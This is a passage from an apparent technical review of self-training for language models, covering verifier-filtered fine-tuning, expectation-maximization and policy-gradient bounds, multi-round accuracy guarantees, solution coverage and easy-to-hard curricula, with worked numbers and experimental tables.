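where $B$ measures the average distance between two models' output distributions. The ideal model may spread its probability over many correct solutions, so the theorem does not need a single true label. It does need the allowed models to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also allowed. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not satisfy this.

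Moving closer to the ideal model does not always make a model more accurate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 17, with probability 80% for one wording of the question about Alice and 40% for another, answers 7 otherwise, and the two wordings are equally common. If $B$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the coherent model answers 17 with probability 62% for both wordings, so average accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. If the model starts at 30% and 10% instead, the coherent model answers 17 with probability of about 18% for both. The average log loss falls from 1.75 to 1.72, as Mohri and colleagues' theorem guarantees, but accuracy drops from 20% to 18%.

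## What a reliable verifier guarantees

If a verifier, such as an answer key or a proof checker, never makes a mistake, the rate at which it accepts a model's solutions to a question equals the model's accuracy on that question. Filtered fine-tuning then has no wrong pseudolabels to correct, and no expansion argument is needed to explain a rise in accuracy. The size of the possible rise depends on how many correct solutions the model finds and what it learns from them.

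### The ideal update

Let $\pi(a\mid q)$ be the probability that the current model gives solution $a$ to question $q$, and $\alpha(q)$ its acceptance rate. With unlimited samples, the accepted solutions to $q$ follow the distribution

$$\pi^+(a\mid q)=\frac{\pi(a\mid q)\,\mathbf 1[a\text{ passes}]}{\alpha(q)} .$$

Fine-tuning looks for the model $\pi'$ that gives these solutions the highest average log-probability. That average splits into two parts:

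$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^+}[\log\pi'(a\mid q)]=-H(\pi^+)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\Vert\,\pi').$$

The entropy $H(\pi^+)$ does not depend on $\pi'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best new model is therefore $\pi^+$ itself, which is always correct on every question that the old model ever solves, whether the old model solves it once in a million attempts or nine times in ten.

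Liu and colleagues point out that this cannot describe real training, because accuracy after one round would then not depend on the starting model. If a question yields only one accepted solution, a flexible model maximises the likelihood by repeating that solution word for word, and developers stop training long before then. The derivation also treats each question separately, while a network answers all questions with the same parameters. The derivation therefore gives no information about questions outside the training set. Questions with no accepted solution drop out.

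Singh and colleagues ran into all these limits with ReST-EM. Accuracy on the training problems rose about linearly with the number of rounds, but on new mathematics problems the gains after the first round were small. On new programming problems, accuracy fell in the second round. They suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 programming problems to train on, compared with 7,500 in mathematics. Even in mathematics, the model produced a correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 problems.

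### Expectation-maximization

A weaker guarantee survives when training stops early. Take one question, and let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the acceptance rates before and after fine-tuning. Let $g$ be the average rise in the log-probability of the old model's accepted solutions:

$$g=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^+}\big[\log\pi'(a)-\log\pi(a)\big].$$

Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

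$$\log\alpha'\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi^+(a)}\right]=\log\alpha+g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha'\ge\alpha\,e^{g}.$$

If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of accepted solutions by 0.5 on average, an acceptance rate of 20% becomes at least 33%.

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from the same inequality. If a developer could perform its reweighting and refitting steps exactly, the average of $\log\alpha$ over the training questions would never fall from one round to the next.

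Average accuracy could still fall. If accuracy drops from 90% to 80% on one question and rises from 1% to 2% on another, the average logarithm of accuracy goes up, but average accuracy drops from 45.5% to 41%. The guarantee also requires $g$ to cover every solution that the old model could produce and the verifier would accept, including those the model never sampled. A model that memorises its five sampled solutions may make the others less likely, and $g$ can then be negative.

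### The link to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one maximises average accuracy directly. Its basic method, the policy gradient, multiplies each sample's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. If $K$ of $N$ samples are correct, the estimate is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i)=\frac KN\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla\log\pi(a_i).$$

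*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the last factor is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted solutions. When training starts from the model that wrote the samples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore move it in the same direction at first and differ only in step length. If 5 of 100 samples pass, the policy gradient's step is one twentieth as long as fine-tuning's. The methods then diverge because only reinforcement learning draws new samples as the model changes.

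Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, relate the two objectives over a whole round. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the proof, which has two steps when applied to a model's own samples:

1. Write the new model's accuracy as an average over the old model's samples, weighting each by how much more likely the new model is to produce it. This gives $J(\pi')=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\tfrac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}\mathbf 1[a\text{ passes}]\big]$.
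2. Apply the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$ to the weight.

The result is

$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;J(\pi)+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf 1[a\text{ passes}]\,\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}\Big].$$

Apart from terms that do not depend on $\pi'$, the right-hand side is the objective of filtered fine-tuning. For a single question the bound equals $\alpha(1+g)$, which is weaker than $\alpha e^g$, but it also holds for average accuracy over many questions. The bound becomes looser as the new model moves away from the old one. With $\alpha=20\%$, the ideal update has $g=\log5\approx1.61$ and reaches 100%, but the bound guarantees only 52%. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the examples during training. They report that this can improve on plain fine-tuning, with a score of 66.7% on AIME 2024.

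Fine-tuning on solutions from people or other models gives extra weight to solutions the model is unlikely to produce. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the policy gradient with the gradient of fine-tuning on reference solutions. The two match if the reward for reproducing a reference solution is $1/\pi(a)$, so a solution to which the model gives a probability of 1% gets 50 times the weight of one at 50%. When a model generates its own training data, it samples unlikely solutions proportionally less often, which cancels the extra weight. This may partly explain why Singh and colleagues got better results from the model's own solutions than from human ones, even when they used the same 5,000 or so questions with one solution each. Their own explanation is that the model's solutions were closer to what it would normally write.

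### What discarded failures could have added

Ignoring failures does not bias the first step. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all of a model's samples, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but it can reduce the noise considerably. If the model solves a question nine times in ten, subtracting 0.9 gives each success a weight of 0.1 and each failure a weight of $-0.9$. The rare failures then have a strong effect on the update, whereas filtered fine-tuning discards them.

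The drawback of removing failures grows as training continues on the same samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing them as a simple way to keep training stable, because lowering the probability of old failures without limit can ruin a model. But removing them also tends to keep the model close to the distribution that produced its samples, which limits how much it can improve before it has to sample again.

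Filtering can also remove the questions that would expose a shortcut. For example, the model that treats "less than" as an instruction to subtract fails the questions on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, so few of them have accepted solutions, and the remaining data fit both the shortcut and the correct method. More generally, *RM-R1* (2025) states that if the shortcut and the correct method disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the filtered examples, a set of $N$ examples contains no disagreement with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If they disagree on 10% of all questions but only 1% of the filtered ones, fifty filtered examples contain no disagreement 61% of the time, compared with 0.5% for fifty unfiltered questions. Filtering has this effect only if disagreements are more common among failures than among successes, which is likely when the model already relies on the shortcut.

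### How far one round can raise accuracy

Liu and colleagues give a guarantee that takes the limited number of samples into account. In the version for correct and incorrect solutions, the model samples up to $m$ solutions per question and keeps the first that passes. Let $n_t$ be the number of accepted solutions in round $t$, $Z$ the average chance that a question yields one, and $\alpha_{\min}$ the lowest such chance for any question. Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of different models that fine-tuning could produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, accuracy on new questions from the same source satisfies

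$$V_{t+1}\;\ge\;1-\frac{Z}{\alpha_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_t}} .$$

The proof compares the trained model with the ideal one, which is never wrong:

1. A standard result on maximum likelihood limits how far the trained model is from the ideal one. Its average error is at most the square root, if questions occur as often as they do in the training data.
2. The training data contain too few hard questions. A question with a chance $\alpha_m(q)$ of yielding an accepted solution has $\alpha_m(q)/Z$ times its normal share.
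3. Restoring the normal shares can therefore multiply the error by at most $Z/\alpha_{\min}$.

More samples per question help because they even out the shares. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 75% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. With one sample per question, the multiplier is $0.40/0.05=8$. With 16 samples, nearly all of the easier half and 56% of the harder half yield at least one correct solution, and the multiplier falls to 1.4. If the square root is 0.1, the limit on the error falls from 80% to 14%.

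### From one round to the next

A more accurate model gets more solutions accepted, so the next round has more training data. This is the feedback that Liu and colleagues see behind repeated improvement. To express it as a formula, they consider one sample for each of $n$ questions per round. They assume that all but a share $\gamma$ of the questions have acceptance rates of at least $c$ times the average accuracy. If the current accuracy is $x$, then with high probability the next one is at least

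$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac1c\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n\,(x-s)}},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta')}{2n}} .$$

The number of accepted solutions is about $nx$, and $s$ allows for an unlucky draw, which has probability at most $\delta'$. Applying $F$ repeatedly gives a guarantee for several rounds.

Take $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.5$, $\gamma=2\%$, $\delta=\delta'=1\%$ and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=50$. Then $F(x)\approx0.98-0.2/\sqrt{x-0.015}$, and the guaranteed accuracies are:

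| Starting accuracy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 29.3% | 60.1% | 71.9% |
| 40% | 65.8% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 74.6% |

The guarantees for all three rounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 94%. The bound keeps rising only if the starting accuracy lies between the two points where $F(x)=x$, here 6.3% and 74.6%. Below 6.3%, too few solutions are accepted for the bound to rise. Between the two points, the bound approaches 74.6% but never exceeds it. With four times as many questions, the interval widens to between 1.8% and 87.2%, but its upper end stays below $1-\gamma$ however many questions there are.

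All of these figures are lower bounds, so a model that starts at 80% might well reach 90%, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues also use the ceiling to explain why gains level off in practice. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because a model could exceed the accuracy that the theorem guarantees.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The bound depends heavily on the size of the model class. The example's value of 50 corresponds to about $5\times10^{19}$ possible models, few enough to number each with 66 bits. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. If all of them were counted, with $c=0.5$, the bound would require roughly 600 billion questions per round for any interval of improvement to exist.

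Liu and colleagues reply that fine-tuning explores far fewer possibilities. They cite successful searches over small archives of candidate agents and evidence that stronger language models need to change in fewer independent directions to learn a task. Both make a smaller effective class of models plausible, but neither gives a number to put into the formula. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing the direction of each quantity's effect than for calculating how many questions a developer needs. It also assumes that fine-tuning could produce the ideal model.

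The assumption about acceptance rates is harder to defend. With $c=0.5$ and an average accuracy of 40%, the model must have at least a 20% chance of solving each of at least 98% of the questions. Liu and colleagues require this condition to hold for every possible mixture of questions, so in effect no question can have much more than twice the acceptance rate of any other. The single-task result requires it only for the mixture in use, but real question sets can violate even this weaker condition. Singh and colleagues' model found no correct solution for about a third of the mathematics problems. If all of those problems have acceptance rates close to zero, $\gamma$ has to be about a third, and the ceiling drops below 67%. Choosing a much smaller $c$ instead would greatly increase the error term.

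### Solution coverage

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, prove a guarantee in which the starting model affects the resources needed for training but not the final accuracy. The guarantee depends on solution coverage, the probability that the starting model assigns to correct solutions. They assume that the model class contains a perfect model and that, for every question, the starting model produces the perfect model's exact solution with probability at least $1/C$, so a smaller $C$ means better coverage.

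Their procedure takes one round:

1. For each of $n$ questions, draw $C\log(4nC/\delta)$ solutions from the starting model and remove duplicates.
2. Discard solutions with wrong answers and those with probability below $1/C$.
3. Choose the model in the class whose solution is among the survivors for as many questions as possible.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model reaches accuracy $1-\varepsilon$ if $n$ is at least a constant times

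$$\frac{d\,\log(T|\Sigma|C)\,\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $T$ is the length of a solution in tokens, $|\Sigma|$ the size of the vocabulary and $d$ a measure of how varied the models in the class are.

Step 1 draws enough samples that, with high probability, the perfect model's solution survives for every question, so some model fits the training data perfectly. The proof must then show that a model that fits the training questions also does well on new ones. At most $C$ solutions per question can each have a probability of $1/C$ or more, so the set of survivors is small. If a model's solution is not in the set, there is a first token at which it stops matching the start of any survivor. Counting the places where this can happen shows that the models in the class can produce at most $(enCT)^d$ different patterns of success and failure on the $n$ questions, which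 is few enough for training results to carry over to new questions.

Poor coverage barely affects the number of questions needed, which depends on $C$ only through a logarithm, but it raises the number of samples roughly in proportion to $C$. With 10,000 questions and $\delta=1\%$, the procedure draws about 175 solutions per question if $C=10$. If $C=1{,}000$, it draws about 22,000 per question and 221 million in total. Rajaraman and colleagues note that this much sampling is unavoidable without a curriculum, since the model needs about $C$ attempts to find even one correct solution.

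The guarantee covers deterministic models, which always give the same solution to a question, and questions with a single correct answer. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a version in which coverage fails on a small share of questions. A greater obstacle for language models is that $C$ refers to one exact text. If the starting model gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 95%, the whole text has a probability of about 0.0035%, so $C$ is about 28,500. The model might still solve the question half the time by writing other correct solutions.

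### Easy questions supply most of the data

Even a perfect verifier gives hard questions a small share of the training set. With 64 samples per question, the numbers are:

| Acceptance rate | Chance of at least one accepted solution | Average number accepted | Average number kept, at most ten per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 57.6 | 10 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 32 | 10 |
| 5% | 96% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
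| 1% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.064 | 0.064 |

If every correct solution is kept, a question that the model solves 90% of the time supplies 900 times as many examples as one it solves 0.1% of the time. With 64 samples per question, keeping at most ten correct solutions, as ReST-EM does, cuts the ratio to about 156, and keeping only one cuts it to 16. Drawing more samples helps slowly. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses 96 samples per training question in expert iteration. Compared with 64, that raises the chance of at least one correct solution from 47% to 62% for a question the model solves 1% of the time, but the chance is still only 9% for one it solves 0.1% of the time.

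A cap also changes what training optimizes. Fine-tuning on every accepted solution initially moves the model in the direction that raises the average acceptance rate fastest. If every question has at least one accepted solution and the developer keeps exactly one for each, training initially raises the average *logarithm* of the acceptance rate. An improvement from 1% to 2% then counts as much as one from 45% to 90%. The exact form of the expectation-maximization argument also weights every question equally.

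Singh and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how often the base model solved them and found that every group improved. The largest gains came on problems with initial success rates between 25% and 75%. Easier problems had less room to improve, and problems below 25% contributed fewer solutions, though they may also be harder to learn.

### Measured gains by round

Gains from early self-training loops levelled off, as STaR's did without its hints. ReST-EM improved accuracy on the mathematics benchmark by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 for a larger one, with most of the gain in the first round. The larger model scored 41.9% after three rounds, but before any fine-tuning it could already score 44.0% by taking the most common of 64 answers. The whole gain could therefore have come from making existing ability more reliable. Fine-tuning also raised the score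 for the most common answer to 48.8%.

Gu and colleagues measured three rounds of expert iteration in ProofOptimizer, a model that shortens formal proofs. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and the proof checker Lean identified the valid ones. They then trained the model on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. They tested the model on proofs from two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench, whose proofs are much longer. The table gives the average reduction in length from a single attempt.

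| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 17.6% | 33.4% | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| PutnamBench | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

The gains on miniF2F shrank from 15.8 points to 3.9. On PutnamBench they were small but fairly steady, with no plateau after three rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, with one sample per question. The figures are percentage accuracies before training and after each of three rounds. GSM8K contains school word problems, and the DeepMind Mathematics questions come from the easy level of nine topics.

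| Model | GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 → 3.6 → 3.1 → 2.7 | 18.9 → 35.2 → 36.4 → 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 → 7.0 → 6.0 → 5.6 | 37.0 → 46.0 → 51.0 → 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 → 11.8 → 13.0 → 13.6 | 55.9 → 61.3 → 67.3 → 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 → 19.2 → 20.2 → 20.2 | 74.0 → 77.0 → 81.4 → 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 → 28.7 → 29.8 → 30.7 | 85.1 → 86.7 → 90.9 → 92.8 |
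| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 → 41.5 → 43.1 → 43.8 | 97.9 → 95.7 → 96.2 → 96.7 |

The pattern fits the theory's interval, with little or no lasting gain at either extreme. The two Llama declines on GSM8K are under half a point and could be noise. Several GSM8K scores are also surprisingly low for these models, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. Comparing different models also mixes task difficulty with other differences between the models. Liu and colleagues avoided this in a separate experiment that used one Llama model on shortest-path problems of varying difficulty. Its starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78% across the tasks. The model tended to get worse on the easiest tasks and became unstable on the hardest, sometimes losing all ability to find paths of a certain length.

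A reliable verifier does not prevent a model from getting worse when it trains on too few examples. With 600 GSM8K questions per round, about 165 of which would yield an accepted solution, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 27.5% to 21.6% after one round and had recovered only to 23.5% after three. With 2,400 questions per round, it rose to 30.7%. Sampling up to 16 solutions for each of the 2,400 questions raised the final score to 32.9%.

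There is weaker evidence for the feedback itself, in which more accepted solutions could help sustain improvement. As Qwen3-8B improved from 27.5% to 30.7%, its expected number of accepted solutions per round grew from about 660 to 740, which would shrink the error term in the bound by only about 5%. The smallest Llama model nearly doubled its accuracy on DeepMind Mathematics in the first round, so it had nearly twice as many accepted solutions for the second. It gained only 1.3 points in that second round.

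Developers often switch to reinforcement learning when repeated rounds stop improving the model. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for operating computers, pools the verified task records from all rounds, restarts fine-tuning from the same base model each time, and then uses reinforcement learning to get past the plateau. After two rounds of expert iteration, Gu and colleagues compared a third round with reinforcement learning. The third round raised the average reduction on miniF2F proofs from 45.1% to 49.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 63.6%. But with 32 attempts per proof, expert iteration was slightly ahead, at 72.3% against 70.9%, because reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts less varied.

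## Moving from easy to hard questions

A question that the model never solves adds no training examples to filtered fine-tuning, however reliable the verifier is. The model may still learn to solve such questions by training on easier ones first, because each round can make slightly harder questions solvable. This works only if the steps in difficulty are small enough and errors don't build up from one step to the next. Self-training theory for classifiers has a version of both conditions.

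### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied classifiers whose inputs change over time. One of their datasets contains school portraits from 1905 to 1973, and the task is to predict gender. A network trained on labelled photographs taken up to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only about 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%.

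Gradual self-training uses the years in between. The classifier labels the next batch of photographs, a student trains on those labels, and the student labels the batch after that. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the classifier after batch $t$ is

$$h_t=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),h_{t-1}(x)\big),$$

where $S_t$ is the unlabelled batch and $\ell$ the loss. This reached 84% on the latest portraits.

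The theorem covers linear classifiers with weights of length at most $R$, trained to keep every example at least $1/R$ from the decision boundary, a distance called the margin. Suppose no example moves more than $\rho$ from one batch to the next. If $\rho<1/R$, an example that was classified correctly with a full margin stays on the right side of the boundary, so its pseudolabel is correct. Training then restores the student's margin, which prepares it for the next shift.

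Real classifiers start with some errors. Let $L_t$ be the average loss on batch $t$, where a wrong prediction counts as 1, a correct one outside the margin as 0, and a correct one inside the margin as something in between. With unlimited unlabelled data,

$$L_{t+1}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t+\alpha^\star,$$

where $\alpha^\star$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can achieve. If the initial loss is $\alpha_0\ge\alpha^\star$, the loss after $T$ steps is at most $\alpha_0$ times $\big(2/(1-\rho R)\big)^{T+1}$.

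This factor is at least 2 per step, so dividing a shift into smaller steps helps only up to a point. If the inputs move by two margins in total, the bound multiplies the initial loss by 1,296 with three steps, 1,024 with four, 1,372 with five and about 24,000 with ten. With four steps, the initial loss would have to be about 0.01% to guarantee a final loss near 10%.

Kumar and colleagues constructed an example in which the loss doubles every two steps even with unlimited data, so the exponential growth in the proof can actually occur, though it is a worst case. The loss grows at most linearly if the inputs do not change between batches. If the two classes are round Gaussian clouds that move slowly, a classifier that starts close enough to the best one recovers the best one at every step.

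Gradual self-training also needs regularisation, here a limit on the size of the weights. Without this limit, the student can fit every pseudolabel perfectly by multiplying all its teacher's weights by a large number, which doesn't move the boundary. Hard labels matter for a similar reason, because a student can fit soft labels perfectly by copying its teacher.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows how much the order of the data can matter. The labelled digits were nearly upright, the unlabelled digits were rotated by 5 to 60 degrees, and the test digits were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

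| Training | Accuracy on the most rotated digits |
|---|---|
| Labelled digits only | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the most rotated digits | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled digits together | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% |

In a separate comparison, gradual self-training scored 83.8%, but only 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels.

Kumar and colleagues then replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures of nearly upright and strongly rotated digits, raising the share of strongly rotated digits by 5 percentage points at a time. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as without any intermediate batches. Each mixture differed only slightly from the last, but no individual digit was halfway between upright and rotated. By analogy, a set of very easy and very hard questions may have a medium average difficulty without containing any medium-difficulty questions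 for a language model to learn from.

### Labelling slightly longer problems

The closest test of this idea with transformers comes from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They first trained small, 14-million-parameter models on short problems with correct answers. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits can often add 17-digit numbers too, so in each round they had the model solve 50,000 slightly longer problems and added its answers to the training data for the next round. They used no answer key after the first stage.

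| Task | Longest labelled problems | Filter | Longest problems reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, written with the last digit first | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 characters | None | Over 120 characters |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | About 70 digits, with over 98% accuracy |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | Length and majority vote | 9 by 9 digits |
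| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | Majority vote | 30 moves |

Self-training failed on the last three tasks without a filter. After seven unfiltered rounds of training on multiplication, accuracy on 6-by-6-digit problems was 13.7%. With both filters, it was nearly perfect.

The length filter works because most wrong answers to longer problems are too short, often because the model skips a step. In multiplication, Lee and colleagues dropped any answer more than 10 tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. For the majority vote, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer if at least four agreed. On 5-by-6-digit multiplication, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. In mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked each path. Checking every move helped much more than checking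 only that the path ended in the right place.

Step size also mattered here. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 multiplication worked poorly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Larger steps worked in later rounds. Adding every length on which the model was already at least 99% accurate cut the rounds needed to reach 10-by-10 multiplication from 41 to 19. But measuring that accuracy required correct answers, so a developer without them would need another way to choose which lengths to add.

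*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves a theorem about problems in which a model tracks a state through a series of operations. If exactly one operation leads from any state to any other, training on short problems is enough for the model to solve much longer ones. If several operations can have the same effect on a state, just as many different shuffles move a given card to the same place, training on short problems lets the model solve problems that are longer only by a constant factor. Training the model on its own labels for problems that double in length each round overcomes this limit.

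All these tasks have an obvious measure of difficulty, and the same procedure solves short and long problems. School mathematics rarely has either property. The method also works only if the model can already solve some problems slightly harder than those it was trained on. Lee and colleagues note that models trained on multiplication without written steps cannot do this, so self-training cannot start.

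### How errors grow from one level to the next

When a model labels its own problems, mistakes at one level become training data for the next. Suppose each new level adds wrong labels on 1% of the problems, and wrong labels from the previous level carry over with a factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1}=a\,e_t+1\%,\qquad e_0=0.$$

If $a=1$, the errors add up. If $a>1$, the student makes more mistakes than its training labels contained, and if $a<1$, it corrects some of them.

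| Level | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ | $a=1.2$ | $a=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 5% | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10% | 26.0% | 100% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 15% | 72.0% | 100% |

The rate of new errors is the same in every column, so the differences come from $a$. Even a filter that isn't very accurate can change the outcome. With $a=1.5$, removing half of the wrong labels at each level reduces the effective $a$ to 0.75 and the rate of new errors to 0.5%, so the error rate settles near 2%.

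Lee and colleagues observed such runaway growth and called it an error avalanche. To find out what triggers it, they added wrong answers to the training data for last-digit-first addition and continued for five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a certain level, then collapsed, and that level was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Missing digits and small changes to the final digits, which resemble the models' own mistakes, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. A regular mistake is probably easier to learn and repeat on longer problems than a random one.

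When a starting model was less than 98% accurate on 11-digit addition, training on more of its own 11-digit answers made it worse. Models also memorised mistakes, and their accuracy on 19-digit problems with wrong labels fell over later rounds. They could still learn to solve longer problems if wrong labels were rare enough.

### When easy-to-hard order beats a fixed mixture

A perfect verifier prevents this growth because it rejects wrong solutions. The order of the questions can still matter, because it affects how many solutions the verifier accepts. Easy questions yield many accepted solutions while the model is weak. Training on these solutions may improve the model enough that more of its solutions to the hard questions are accepted later.

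Liu and colleagues analyse this with $L$ levels of difficulty and $L$ rounds. The curriculum draws $n$ questions from level 1 in the first round, from level 2 in the second, and so on. The fixed mixture draws $n$ questions per round from all levels equally. The levels must keep their relative difficulty during training. If $V_i$ is the model's accuracy on level $i$, then

$$\left(\frac{i+1}{i}\right)^{\beta'}\le\frac{V_i}{V_{i+1}}\le\left(\frac{i+1}{i}\right)^{\beta}.$$

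Larger exponents mean larger gaps, and a larger difference between $\beta'$ and $\beta$ means more uncertainty about their size.

The proof chains together the single-task bound. After each round, it multiplies the guaranteed accuracy by $\big(t/(t+1)\big)^{\beta}$ to allow for the harder level that comes next. At the end, it converts accuracy on the hardest level into average accuracy over all levels. The curriculum has the better guarantee under three conditions:

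- The gaps are moderate. If they are tiny, order hardly matters, and if they are very large, too few solutions pass at the next level.
- Each round has enough questions. Below a critical number, the range of starting accuracies for which the curriculum has the better guarantee shrinks sharply.
- The starting model is accurate enough for the guarantee to improve from round to round.

For example, take three levels, $\beta'=0.1$, $\beta=0.2$, an average starting accuracy of 30%, and the same constants as in the earlier single-task example. With 10,000 questions per round, the final guarantee is 76.7% for the curriculum and 74.2% for the mixture. With 4,000 per round, it is 48.1% for the curriculum and 49.5% for the mixture.

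These comparisons are between lower bounds, so they do not prove that the curriculum produces a better model. The assumption about gaps is also hard to satisfy as a model improves. With three levels and $\beta'=0.4$, accuracy on the easiest level must be at least 1.55 times accuracy on the hardest. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model could never solve more than about 64% of the hardest questions.

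The predictions nevertheless fit the experiments fairly well. On shortest-path problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest when $\beta'$ was between 0.2 and 0.5. For most starting accuracies between 35% and 55%, the curriculum began to outperform the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on ten types of question from DeepMind Mathematics, which come in easy, medium and hard versions. They compared the fixed mixture with a fully staged curriculum and with partly staged ones, which keep some questions from the other levels in every round. The table gives the difference from the mixture in percentage points for five of the ten types.

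| Type of question | Best partly staged curriculum | Fully staged curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting several numbers | +17.1 | +10.6 |
| Multiplying and dividing several numbers | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Lowest common multiples | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Place values | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| Roots to the nearest integer | +2.5 | −6.6 |

Full staging helped on six of the ten types and hurt on four. On nine of the ten, the best partly staged curriculum did better than the fully staged one, perhaps because the model keeps training on the other levels. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Liu and colleagues left out types on which the schedule made little difference, and the middle column shows the best of four schedules, chosen after the results were known.

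Gains from an easy-to-hard curriculum can come from the extra rounds of training rather than the order of the problems. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a 4-billion-parameter model that judged its own solutions to logic puzzles improved from 31.0% to 44.8% with such a curriculum, but it also reached 44.1% after three rounds without one.

### Choosing questions by the model's failures

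A developer may not know which questions are hard. In an autocurriculum, the model's own results determine what it trains on next. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this can make training much cheaper, using boosting, a classical method that combines many mediocre models into an accurate one:

1. Train a model on a small set of questions, using rejection sampling, until it answers about three quarters of them correctly.
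2. Run the models trained so far on new questions and check their answers.
3. Choose a new training set that gives more weight to questions that many of them get wrong, and train another model on it.
4. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, answer each question with the models' most common answer, which is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions.

The saving comes from sampling heavily on fewer questions. If the starting model's chance of producing the correct solution is $1/C$, plain rejection sampling draws about $C$ solutions for every training question, or about $dC/\varepsilon$ in total, where $d$ again measures the variety of possible models. The autocurriculum draws that many only for the questions it selects. Checking whether the current models already solve a question takes just one answer from each of them. The total is about

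$$dC+\frac d\varepsilon .$$

With $C=1{,}000$ and a target error of 1%, plain rejection sampling needs about $100{,}000\,d$ solutions, while the autocurriculum needs about $1{,}100\,d$, roughly 90 times fewer. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which could change the ratio considerably.

The guarantee applies to the combined vote, so a developer would have to run all the models or train a single one to imitate them. Like the one-round guarantee, it requires a perfect verifier and solution coverage on every question. The autocurriculum therefore makes more efficient use of rare successes, but it does not make questions with almost no chance of success solvable.

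### Building long solutions from short ones

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that intermediate problems can make such questions solvable if long problems consist of short ones. Their model must apply an unknown rule $T$ times, where each step depends only on the current state and the next input. A simple case is keeping a running total on a clock face.

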